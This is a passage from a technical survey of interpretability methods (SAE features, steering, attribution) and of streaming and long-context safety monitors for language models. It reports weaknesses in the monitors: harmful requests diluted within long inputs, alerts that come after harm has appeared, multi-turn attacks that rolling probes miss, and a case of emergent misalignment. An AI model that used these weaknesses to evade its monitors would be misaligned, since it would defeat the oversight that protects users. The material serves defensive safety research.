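A steering experiment tested whether the specific descriptions were related to what the features do. The team gave the model the opening of a document, at least 400 tokens long, and let it continue normally. They then had it continue with each feature in a pair raised to twice its earlier activation in that document. Gemini judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages that had activated one feature or the other, or whether this was unclear.

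For the 11 pairs with the best results, Gemini called 2% to 5% of its judgements unclear when the comparison passages came from the same document, and 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. Part of this gap is expected, because a continuation usually has more in common with its own document than with others. The direction in which steering changed Gemini's judgements is better evidence. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of these changes were towards the intended member.

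Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may use these directions to track which topic is active. They cannot rule out that each feature represents a single general property that is hard to put into words. They also note that a description of any feature may fit passages from one document too closely.

If the first explanation is right, no window length will produce a description that is both specific and general. A longer window from one document would add detail about that document, while a description based on several documents would include only what they share. To explain the model's behaviour on a particular text, a researcher would have to describe the feature again using that text, then check by steering or ablation that the description fits the feature's effect there.

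### Testing descriptions by changing the output

For features that are easier to describe by their effects, Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring. They start with 64-token prompts in which the feature is active, and cut each one immediately after the first token that activates it. The model then writes up to eight more tokens, both normally and with the feature's direction added from the last token of the prompt onwards. A scorer reads the results and estimates how probable the description is as an account of what the passage contains more of. The score is

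S = mean log p(z | text with the feature added) − mean log p(z | normal text)

where z is the description and p is the probability that the scorer gives it. If the average log probability of "reputation" is −9 after normal text and −6 after text with the feature added, S is 3. The intervention has then made the description about 20 times more probable, since e³ ≈ 20.

The explainer for this test receives ten other prompts, each with the tokens whose probabilities rose most when the team added the feature. It does not need the document's original continuation either.

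The prompts end at the first active token so that the feature's activation is zero before it. If the feature had fired earlier, later positions could pick up its influence through attention, and the normal text might already show the effect the test is meant to measure. The cut also matters for ablation, which the team tried too. Setting the feature to zero from the last token onwards removes it from the whole text only if it was inactive before that. The last token keeps its original activation after the cut, so the intervention begins where the feature naturally fires.

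The drawbacks of this cut are that the first activation may be much weaker than the peak and that features that fire often will have very short prompts. A feature active on a random tenth of all tokens first activates after about ten tokens on average. Context-binding latents are active at least that often, though in long runs rather than at random, so many of their prompts could end before the topic is clear. The steering experiment by Sun and colleagues, which uses openings of at least 400 tokens, suits these features better.

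In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, real SAE features had higher intervention scores than features from a randomly initialised SAE, and their own descriptions scored higher than descriptions shuffled between features. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features that look uninterpretable from the text that activates them have effects that are easy to describe. The "reputation" feature, for instance, had a detection score of only 0.6. Intervention scores were higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output. Since the model writes at most eight new tokens, the test would miss any effect that appears later.

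## Which tokens to count when a response is attributed to features

Cutting a text just after a feature's peak doesn't change the feature's activation at the peak, because of the causal mask. The cut can still change the feature's attribution, which depends on what the model went on to write. A researcher has to decide which of the model's words to explain and at which tokens to count the feature's contribution. Either decision can change which features seem most important.

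### From ablation to attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a study from OpenAI, derive attribution from ablation. They measure a feature's strength at a token as p = a · d, where a is the model's activation there and d is the feature's decoder direction. Ablation replaces p with p̄, its average over many prompts, and the result is the change in the loss L on a given completion:

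ΔL = L(p̄) − L(p)

The loss is higher when the model gives the completion a lower probability, so a positive ΔL means the feature had been making the completion more likely.

Measuring ΔL takes a separate run of the model for each feature, and OpenAI typically uses SAEs with two million features. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids this by treating the loss as a straight line near p:

L(p̄) ≈ L(p) + L′(p) (p̄ − p)

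The slope L′(p) equals g · d, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. Subtracting L(p) from both sides gives

ΔL ≈ −(g · d)(p − p̄)

The right-hand side is the attribution. One backward pass through the model gives g at every token, and the rest of the calculation is multiplication. Templeton and colleagues used a formula of the same form for the Kobe Bryant example, but with a baseline of zero instead of the average. Their formula has no minus sign because it uses an output score instead of the loss.

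The approximation is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between p and p̄. Suppose the output is a probability that follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᵖ), with p at 6 and a baseline of 0. Ablation lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so attribution predicts a drop of only 0.015. Integrated gradients takes more computation because it averages the slope at several points between the baseline and the actual value. Using the slopes at 1, 3 and 5, it predicts a drop of 0.497.

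Averaging slopes works less well if the model's computation changes abruptly along the way. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied integrated gradients to the input tokens of OLMoE, a model whose router sends each token to a few experts. In theory, the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. Their sum was far from this difference when the router selected experts again at every step, and much closer when Nguyen kept the selection fixed.

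In the case studies by Templeton and colleagues, attribution had a correlation of 0.8 with the effect of ablation. That is high enough to shortlist features for ablation, but these tests covered only the next token.

### Direct and delayed effects

In the river sentence, a feature on "bank" can have a direct effect on the next word, "gave", and a delayed effect, through attention, on "town".

The log probability of a whole continuation is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

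log p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to T

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens that follow it. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a feature's attribution for the continuation is the sum of its attributions for the individual tokens. The table gives invented attributions for two features at "bank".

| Feature | gave | way | near | town | Total |
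|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges of rivers and lakes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Things that might collapse | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

If a researcher cuts the text after "bank" and scores only the next token, "gave", the collapse feature matters more than seven times as much as the river feature. Over the whole continuation, the river feature matters more than the collapse feature. The first result is correct for "gave", but reporting it as an explanation of the rest of the sentence would be a mistake.

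*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) averages over the continuation instead of summing, to compare continuations of different lengths. Averaging can hide a strong effect on a single word. The river feature's effect of 1.5 on "town" adds 0.375 to the average over four tokens, but only 0.015 to an average over 100.

An attribution for one response may not hold for a paraphrase that the model could also have written. Cho and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 500 different answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions and attributed each answer to the prompt's features. Some answers with nearly the same meaning had very different attributions, while some with different meanings had similar ones.

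A feature can also have a delayed effect through the words the model generates. If removing it makes the model generate "collapsed" instead of "gave", the new word becomes part of the input for the next one. Attribution doesn't measure this effect because it keeps the original continuation fixed. Measuring it requires letting the model generate a new continuation, as in the resampling experiments described later.

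The model's own earlier words can receive attribution that belongs partly to the prompt. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive attribution for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", but if only the prompt's tokens can, most of it goes to "black". In tests on 120 questions, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the attribution for the next token, and the question received 25%. Concluding that the question mattered less would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, because the question had also shaped the generated tokens. The same mistake can happen with features, since a feature active on a generated word may only be passing on information from the prompt.

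### Paired completions from the same prompt

Dupre la Tour and Mossing wanted to find the features that caused bad behaviour in two models. One had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. Earlier work at OpenAI had compared each feature's activation before and after fine-tuning of the first kind. That method needs two closely related models, and the features whose activations differ most may not cause the behaviour.

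The new method needs only the misaligned model. The researchers chose prompts to which it sometimes responded well and sometimes badly, and sampled one completion of each kind. This gave 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second. They computed each feature's attribution at every prompt token, once for the bad completion C and once for the good completion C′. They then averaged the difference over the prompt's tokens, and then over the pairs.

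Because the two completions follow the same prompt, the causal mask guarantees that the activations on the prompt are identical. At each token, the difference in attribution therefore comes entirely from the gradients:

difference = −((g_C − g_C′) · d)(p − p̄)

Suppose a feature is 2 above its average strength at some token. The slope of the loss along its direction is −0.3 for the bad completion and 0.1 for the good one. Its attributions are 0.6 and −0.2, a difference of 0.8. Another feature, which helps the model write fluent English, is 5 above its average and has a slope of −0.4 for both completions. Its attribution is 2.0 each time, so the difference is zero. Comparing pairs this way removes features that support any reasonable response to the prompt.

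Averaging over the whole prompt also avoids having to choose a peak token. But the method counts features only on the prompt, so if a feature becomes active after the model has begun a hostile sentence and then sustains the hostility, the method attributes nothing to that activity.

To check the results, the researchers steered with each of the 100 features that had the largest differences in attribution. They subtracted each feature from the misaligned model and added it to a separate model that behaved well, and GPT-5 graded the new completions. They did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. In both case studies, the attribution list contained more features that could change the behaviour, and the average change was larger. This is good evidence that attribution finds influential features more efficiently, but it does not show how much each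 feature contributed to the original 35 or 148 bad completions.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing think attribution works best on completions sampled from the model itself (on-policy completions), though they report no experiment comparing these with other texts. Their reason is that a gradient alone identifies features that could make a completion more likely, while attribution also takes into account whether those features were active, because it is meant to find what caused the completion. If a person or another model wrote the text, the studied model's activations did not cause it, so attribution would show only which features raise or lower the probability the model assigns to that text.

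The same feature came first in both case studies. It was also the strongest of all the tested features for steering, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described it in two ways, depending on the evidence:

| Evidence | Description |
|---|---|
| Web passages with the highest activations | Long political arguments about policy, government and ideology |
| Completions written while steering with the feature | Provocative, aggressive text, often with violent or extreme rhetoric |

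The tokens that the feature most directly promotes, such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", fit the second description better, and the researchers named the feature "provocative". Heated language is common in political writing, which may be why the passages that activate the feature most strongly are all about politics, even though it can activate on other subjects. Someone who read only those passages would have little reason to connect the feature with bad health advice or flattery.

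### The peak and the place of influence

A feature's attribution at a token is large only if the feature is active there and the output is sensitive to it there. One condition can hold without the other. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and compared "sad" with "happy" as the next word. A feature for wanting to be alone was active from the word "alone" onwards, but ablating it had an effect at only some of these tokens.

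Poetry is a harder test, because a rhyme depends on a word from the previous line. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model began the next line. Steering with such features changed the rhyme only when the researchers applied it at the line break, so in this example the features were active where they had influence.

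Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce this with four much smaller open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters). The features came from cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward blocks. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. Jacopin subtracted the features for the natural rhyme, added a feature for a different word, and measured how likely the model was to write that word. He repeated this at every token of the prompt and at eight strengths.

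In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, steering worked at only one position, which was the last token of the prompt in six cases and the token before it in the seventh. The new word reached a substantial probability in only two combinations, 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. Steering at the line breaks had no effect on the rhyme.

The features were inactive on the last token in all seven combinations. Subtracting a feature that is already off cannot suppress it, so the steering instead added new directions to the residual stream. Three rhyme features in Gemma had activations of exactly zero on the last token when the encoder was applied to the correct vector. An earlier analysis had found them active because it used the wrong vector.

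Jacopin also steered with random features to test whether the position of the greatest effect depended on rhyme. In most trials, steering with these features also had its greatest effect at the last token, though it never raised the probability of any of the words they promote above 0.003. The strength of the effect in Gemma and Llama was therefore specific to the rhyme features, but its position was not. The model computes the next word at the last token, so that is the easiest place to push any word into the output.

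These prompts left the model nothing to plan, since only the rhyming word was missing. In a further test, Jacopin stopped the poem at the last line break, steered there, and let the model write the whole line. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B with the added word "around", out of 720 lines in each condition:

| Result | No steering | Steering at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Line begins with "around" | 0 | 703 |
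| Line ends with "around" or a word that rhymes with it | 21 | 38 |
| Line ends with such a word and does not contain "around" | 17 | 0 |

The steering had a very strong direct effect, but no delayed effect on the rhyme. The rise from 21 to 38 disappears after excluding lines that contain the injected word. A typical steered line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the new word and keeps the original rhyme.

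The transcoder features might have been the wrong ones, because Jacopin chose them for the words they directly favour. Activation patching avoids this problem by copying the model's entire vector from one run into another. For Gemma 2 2B, he replaced the vector at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The test could have missed an effect that changed fewer than about 1.4% of lines.

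Larger models differ in whether they use information about the coming rhyme from the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes that could read the rhyme from the line break in the largest models of three families. They then patched the vector there to see whether the models used this information. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at one of the middle layers switched the rhyme in 63% of samples, although this figure is based on just five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect, but patching the last word of the previous line did change the rhyme.

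In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found across a range of models that steering at the end of one line can change the rhyme in the next. So steering can have delayed effects, even though none appeared at the line break in Jacopin's small models.

The token where a feature is most active, or where steering has the largest effect, is not necessarily where the feature influenced the original response. In Jacopin's first test, the output was very sensitive to steering at the last token, but the rhyme features had zero activation there, so their attribution measured from a baseline of zero would also have been zero. To find where a feature did contribute, a researcher can compute attribution at every token where it is active and check the largest values by ablation.

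### Attribution graphs

Attribution between features can show how an effect travels from one token to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs for this purpose. Each node is a feature at one token, an input token, a possible output, or an error where the transcoder failed to reproduce the model. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

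A = aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is how much the target's input changes per unit of that activation. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold.

This sum is exact because Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights, and the factors that rescale each vector, at their values from the original run. This makes the connections between features linear, so the straight-line approximation introduces no error. In the actual model these values can change, so the team checks its graphs by intervening on features.

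One drawback is that the graphs cannot show why the model attended to a token. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". The model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt", but the graph omits the first "Aunt"'s role in this, although deleting that token could change the prediction.

The graphs also grow quickly with context length. With N tokens, L layers and k active features per layer at each token, a graph has about N × L × k feature nodes. Doubling the length of the text doubles the nodes and roughly quadruples the possible edges. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges.

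Removing the start of the text would make the graph smaller, but it would also change the activations that the graph is supposed to explain. The team instead runs the model on the full prompt and then prunes the nodes with little influence on the output. In one example, a pruned graph of 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the input to the important nodes, a graph of 55 nodes for 70%, and a graph of 27 nodes for 58%.

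Pruning leaves the model's computation unchanged, so it is more like hiding part of the results than cutting the context. What gets pruned also depends on which output the researcher chose. For example, a graph for the output "gave" would drop a feature on "bank" that mattered only for the output "town".

Even a pruned graph takes a long time to read, and people usually group related features by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group features from their descriptions alone. On 100 prompts that required an intermediate step to reach a capital city, the model found a group for that step in 97. This saves labour, but any mistakes in the descriptions will carry over to the groups.

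### Averaging over a whole turn

Another way to limit the size of a graph is to stop treating each token separately. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs on the average activation over a turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant:

x̄ = (1/n) Σ xₜ, summed over the n tokens in the turn

A ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, studied at four layers with 128 active features each, would have about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000. If the turns were longer, the number of nodes would stay the same.

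Der and colleagues compared four designs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The nested SAE is trained to reproduce single tokens, but half of its features must also reproduce turn averages. The decoupled design uses one SAE for the average and another for each token's difference from it. The table gives the squared error as a share of the activations' squared size, so an SAE that always output zero would score 1.

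| Type of SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

Each of the first two SAEs does badly on the other's task, and the turn-averaged SAE is worse than outputting zero on single tokens. The nested SAE is nearly as good on each task as the SAE specialized for it. The decoupled design is also at a disadvantage for attribution. Its turn-level features cannot affect its token-level ones, since adding the same vector to every token changes the average but not each token's difference from it.

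For a source feature A in one turn and a target feature B in another, the edge weight is

W = (1/n) Σ αₜ (d · gₜ), summed over the n tokens in the source turn

Here αₜ is A's activation, d is its decoder direction, and gₜ is the gradient of B's average input over the target turn. This covers every path from a token in the source turn to a token in the target turn, so it includes effects that appear well after the response starts. For a turn-averaged SAE, αₜ is the same at every token.

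To test the weights, Der and colleagues added a small vector in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature. They made 36,000 of these interventions, covering the 40 strongest edges in each graph across 300 conversations and three types of SAE. The direction of the change almost always matched the sign of the edge. The sizes matched less well, particularly for turn-averaged features and in longer conversations. The added vectors all had the same length, so the interventions tested how sensitive the target was to the source feature, but not the effect of removing the source feature's actual activation.

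A second test used a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with its own instruction, and eight questions that each called for one of those instructions. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points for turn-averaged features. The per-token and nested SAEs gave almost the same results. Turn averaging therefore made the graph smaller but no better at finding the relevant paragraph.

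The clearest advantage came from a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused requests, then complied, and finally repeated itself. Pruning cut the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300. The team then traced the repetition by hand to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With per-token features, the same search led to chemical names and JSON, a data format. This is a single conversation, and the tracing involved human judgement.

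Averaging discards the differences between tokens. If a feature direction has a strength of 7.4 at one token and zero at the other 199 tokens in a turn, its average strength is 0.037, which an SAE would probably ignore. Der and colleagues measured this loss of detail by asking a language model to pick which of ten texts matched a list of active features. It succeeded 95.0% of the time when the lists came from each per-token feature's highest activation, and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features. The turn-averaged lists described a turn's overall character better, winning 79.7% of direct comparisons.

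Averaging over a turn also removes the order of events within it. In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, and the per-token SAE had none. But the average includes tokens before and after the answer, so it cannot show whether the feature was active before the model wrote "95" or only afterwards. Only a feature active before the mistake could have helped cause it. Checking this would require token-level activations from the same turn, for example from the nested SAE, which also had a feature for incorrect answers.

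## Monitors that read a prefix or a window

A monitor can compute an average over a turn only after the turn ends. To stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it, a monitor needs a score at every token, computed from the prefix alone. Most such monitors are either probes on the model's activations or separate, smaller models that read the text. Because of the causal mask, later words cannot change a score the monitor has already given, even if they show that the score was wrong.

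### Finished and unfinished exchanges

A monitor that classifies finished exchanges reads the request and the whole response, then gives one verdict. This works well for checking records afterwards. But chat services usually send words to the user as the model produces them, so the verdict comes after the user has read the answer. The service could hold the answer back until it is complete, which would make the user wait.

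A streaming monitor scores each token as it appears and can stop the response partway. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, point out that this allows two new kinds of mistake. The monitor can stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or it can react only after the user has seen the harmful part.

These mistakes are hard to avoid because the same opening can lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or usable instructions. A monitor could try to detect whether the text so far is harmful, or to forecast whether the exchange will become harmful. A detector should give an ambiguous opening a low score, but a forecaster's score should depend on how such openings usually continue.

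### Training on one label per exchange

Training data often has one label for a whole exchange, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The label is based on all of the exchange, but a monitor's score at token t can depend only on the first t tokens.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a study from Anthropic, illustrate the problem with two exchanges that share a harmless opening. One later turns harmful and the other does not. The activations on the opening are identical in both, so a probe gives its tokens the same probability p of harm. The usual training loss for a token is

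loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is the label. If a share q of the exchanges with this opening are harmful, the average loss is lowest at p = q. With one exchange of each kind, training pushes p to 0.5 throughout the opening. That is a reasonable forecast, but a detector should give the opening a probability near zero.

Cunningham and colleagues make two changes. They start by averaging the probe's scores over the last M tokens:

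z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, with M = 16

Here zₜ is the score at token t before it is converted to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose one token scores 8, which is a probability above 0.999, and the 15 tokens before it score −4. The average over all 16 is −3.25, which is a probability of 0.04, so the isolated spike causes no alarm. Averaging also delays detection. If the scores jump from −4 to 4 and stay there, the average becomes positive only at the ninth token that scores 4.

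The other change is to weight each token's loss by its averaged score:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ), summed over all scored positions j

The temperature τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. This invented example has four positions, of which the first two belong to the shared opening:

| Position | Harmful exchange: score | Weight | Loss | Harmless exchange: score | Weight | Loss |
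|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.002 | 3.05 | −3 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.002 | 3.05 | −3 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.31 | −3 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.877 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.993 | 3.05 |
| Average with equal weights | | | 1.61 | | | 0.80 |
| Average with the weights shown | | | 0.09 | | | 3.03 |

With equal weights, nearly all of the harmful exchange's loss comes from the opening, where the probe's low scores were correct. The new weights almost remove this loss. In the harmless exchange, they raise the loss for the single false alarm at position 4 from 0.80 to 3.03. Cunningham and colleagues want this heavier penalty because one alarm in a streaming system blocks everything that follows.

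However, the weights are only relative. If the probe gave every token of a harmful exchange a score of −3, all the weights would be equal and training would push up every score, including those on the opening. The method therefore needs harmless examples that begin like the harmful ones, which push the opening's scores back down so that only the scores in the harmful part keep rising.

The team trained a probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information out of a model. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and about 1.4% of the attempts got past it. Averaging and weighting each improved the results, and the two together worked best. The test counted an attempt as caught if the probe raised an alert anywhere in the response, so the 1.4% figure does not measure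 how much harmful text the model had written before the alert.

In the system Anthropic tested on live traffic, an alert from the probe sends the exchange to a larger classifier for a combined decision rather than blocking it outright. Alerts sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

### Labels for part of a response

A more direct solution is to label where the harm begins. For each unsafe response, Lenin and colleagues mark an onset, the first character of the passage that makes the response unsafe. They label tokens before the onset as safe and the rest as unsafe. Their monitor is a separate model with 0.8 billion parameters that reads the prompt and the response so far.

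Onset labels were not enough on their own. In the first training set, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were unsafe from the first token, so the monitor could do well by classifying the prompt alone. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and the monitor handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

The monitor was then trained further on 106,043 responses built around its mistakes. About half of the unsafe responses began safely. Averaging the weights of the original and retrained versions produced a monitor with a mean F1 of 83.6 out of 100 on six benchmarks, up from 72.8, and 38% fewer false alarms.

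Their stopping rule also differs from the 16-token average. It stops a response if one token has a probability of harm of at least 0.975, or if two in a row reach 0.70. They wanted a rule that could work on answers of only one to three tokens, which rules that need a long run of high scores cannot do. Benchmarks rarely reveal this weakness because most of their unsafe responses are long.

### Chunk labels and probes with memory

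An AI agent's session can last for hundreds of thousands of tokens, most of them harmless even when the user has a harmful aim. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Reflection AI, November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues divided such sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model chose the boundaries after reading the whole session, but it labelled each chunk using only the conversation up to the end of that chunk, so the label depends on roughly the same text that the monitor will have read by then.

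The team trained the Iris Cyber Probe on more than a million labelled chunks, using activations from Reflection's model Beam. Within each chunk, they used a variant of the softmax weighting from Cunningham and colleagues, since the chunk's label does not show which token is harmful.

To test whether chunk labels help, they trained pairs of probes with the same design and random starting point. One probe in each pair learned from chunk labels and the other from a single label for the whole session, or trace. The table gives the range of scores over three learning rates. The score summarises detection at false-alarm rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect monitor.

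| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding harmful traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.889–0.900 | 0.843–0.863 | 0.939–0.947 |
| One per trace | 0.596–0.654 | 0.614–0.624 | 0.950–0.960 |

Probes trained on trace labels were slightly better at detecting that a session contained harm, but much worse at locating it within the session. A developer who tested the probes only on whole sessions would have chosen the wrong one for stopping harm as it happens.

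Alfano and colleagues also compared stateless and stateful probes. A stateless probe scores a token from its activation alone, while a stateful one also uses information kept from earlier positions. A stateless probe can still respond to earlier text because the activation depends on the prefix. The Iris probe adds a recurrent network that updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token.

The next table compares it with two other probes and with Kimi K3, a large language model that read each chunk and the text before it. The team set every threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless traces in a separate validation set.

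| Monitor | Harmful chunks detected | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful traces detected | Chunk measure, up to 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris probe, recurrent memory | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 0.884 |
| Stateless probe | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 0.835 |
| Probe with attention over earlier tokens | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 0.786 |
| Kimi K3 reading the text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 0.781 |

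Memory does not always help, since the attention probe did worse than the stateless one on the last measure. The recurrent probe performed about as well as the stateless one with 10,000 training chunks and better with more. The comparison between probe designs is less controlled than the one between labels, because each design could use a different layer and different settings.

The gap between 93.1% and 72.7% overstates the Iris probe's advantage over Kimi K3. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, though it was still clearly ahead in the last column, which accounts for false alarms. On whole traces, the two performed almost equally. The probe had been trained on labels made by the same procedure as the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one call per chunk.

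The detection rate for harmful traces also does not measure how early the alerts come. Of the 2,828 harmful traces, the Iris probe gave its first alert before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. It gave no alert in the other 168. It therefore detected 94% of the harmful traces, but in 28% of all harmful traces the first alert came after the first harmful chunk. The probe also flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful traces, compared with 0.8% of the chunks in wholly harmless traces. Some of these alerts may have been correct, because when the team checked by hand, many of the flagged chunks appeared to contain harm that the labels had missed.

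### Probes trained on short inputs

Long inputs cause problems for monitors that combine token scores into one classification. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code. The probes classify each complete prompt before the model begins to answer.

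The designs differ mainly in how they pool the scores v₁ to vₙ at the n tokens:

- **Mean:** average all the scores.
- **Attention:** take an average weighted by softmax weights aₜ, which the probe computes from the activations.
- **MultiMax:** take the highest score for each of several scoring heads and add them up.
- **Rolling attention:** take the weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keep the highest.

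For one head, the last of these is

score = maxₜ (Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ), with both sums over j from t − 9 to t

The results on the long prompts varied enormously:

| Probe | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

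The mean fails because a short harmful request makes up only a tiny part of the total. Attention can correct for this up to a point. Suppose ten tokens contain the harmful request and each has 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they receive 60% of the attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.16% in a prompt of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long inputs, but their own figures show the opposite.

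Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely as the text grows. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 0.09% in a 900-token text and 59% in a 900,000-token text. Rolling attention reduces this risk because a stray token usually has to raise the average of a ten-token window to trigger a false alarm.

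Training on long prompts solved the problem too, but it cost 22 times as much. The rolling design worked almost as well without any long training examples. However, the rolling probe still missed 26% of harmful conversations spread over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations.

These windows apply to the scores, not the model's input, so they don't change the activations. A monitor built on SAE features would have a further problem because SAE reconstructions get worse on texts much longer than those used in training.

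### Text monitors on long inputs

Context length also affects monitors that read text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 safety classifiers, counting different settings of the same model separately, on short labelled passages placed in neutral text from Wikipedia. On average, the classifiers recognised 76% of the unsafe inputs when the inputs were about 250 words long and 25% when they were about 32,000 words long. Their accuracy on safe inputs hardly changed.

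Length and dilution increase together in this test. To separate them, the team also filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage. Recognition then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss in the main test came from dilution.

The explanation is similar to the one for the attention probe. In six classifiers the team studied in detail, the share of the deciding token's attention that went to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five as the neutral text grew. Showing these classifiers only the unsafe passage raised recognition from 47.8% to 70.2%. Showing them an equal amount of randomly chosen neutral text lowered it to 24.0%, so shortening the input helped only when the unsafe passage remained. In practice, the location of that passage is unknown, but splitting the input into chunks and checking each one is a simple way to raise its share of attention.

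### Keeping the start, the end or overlapping windows

If a text is longer than a monitor can read, the developer has to choose what the monitor reads. Keeping only the start is called right truncation. It doesn't change a causal monitor's scores on the tokens that remain, but the monitor misses anything that happens later, such as a change of subject late in a conversation.

A monitor that reads only the end of the context (a left truncation) misses whatever happened earlier and may misjudge the text it does read. An answer such as "yes, use the second one" could be harmless or harmful depending on a question that was cut.

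*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a third option for a monitor with a limited window. It divides the text into overlapping windows, classifies each one separately and flags the text if any window is unsafe. With windows of w tokens that start s tokens apart, a text of n tokens needs

number of windows = 1 + (n − w)/s, rounded up

A 10,000-token text needs four windows if each is w = 4,096 tokens long, with a step of s = 2,048 tokens between window starts. Every passage of up to w − s tokens, here 2,048, falls entirely within at least one window. Smaller steps would extend this guarantee to longer passages but would require more runs.

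Overlapping windows cover every token, but a monitor that uses them can still miss a meaning that depends on two distant parts of the text. Each window after the first is a left truncation, so its first token may also become an attention sink. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of windows. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, four windows would have a 3.9% chance of at least one.

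Repeating essential context in every window can solve part of the problem. To check whether an answer agrees with a long source passage, *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) divides the passage into windows and attaches the full question and answer to each.

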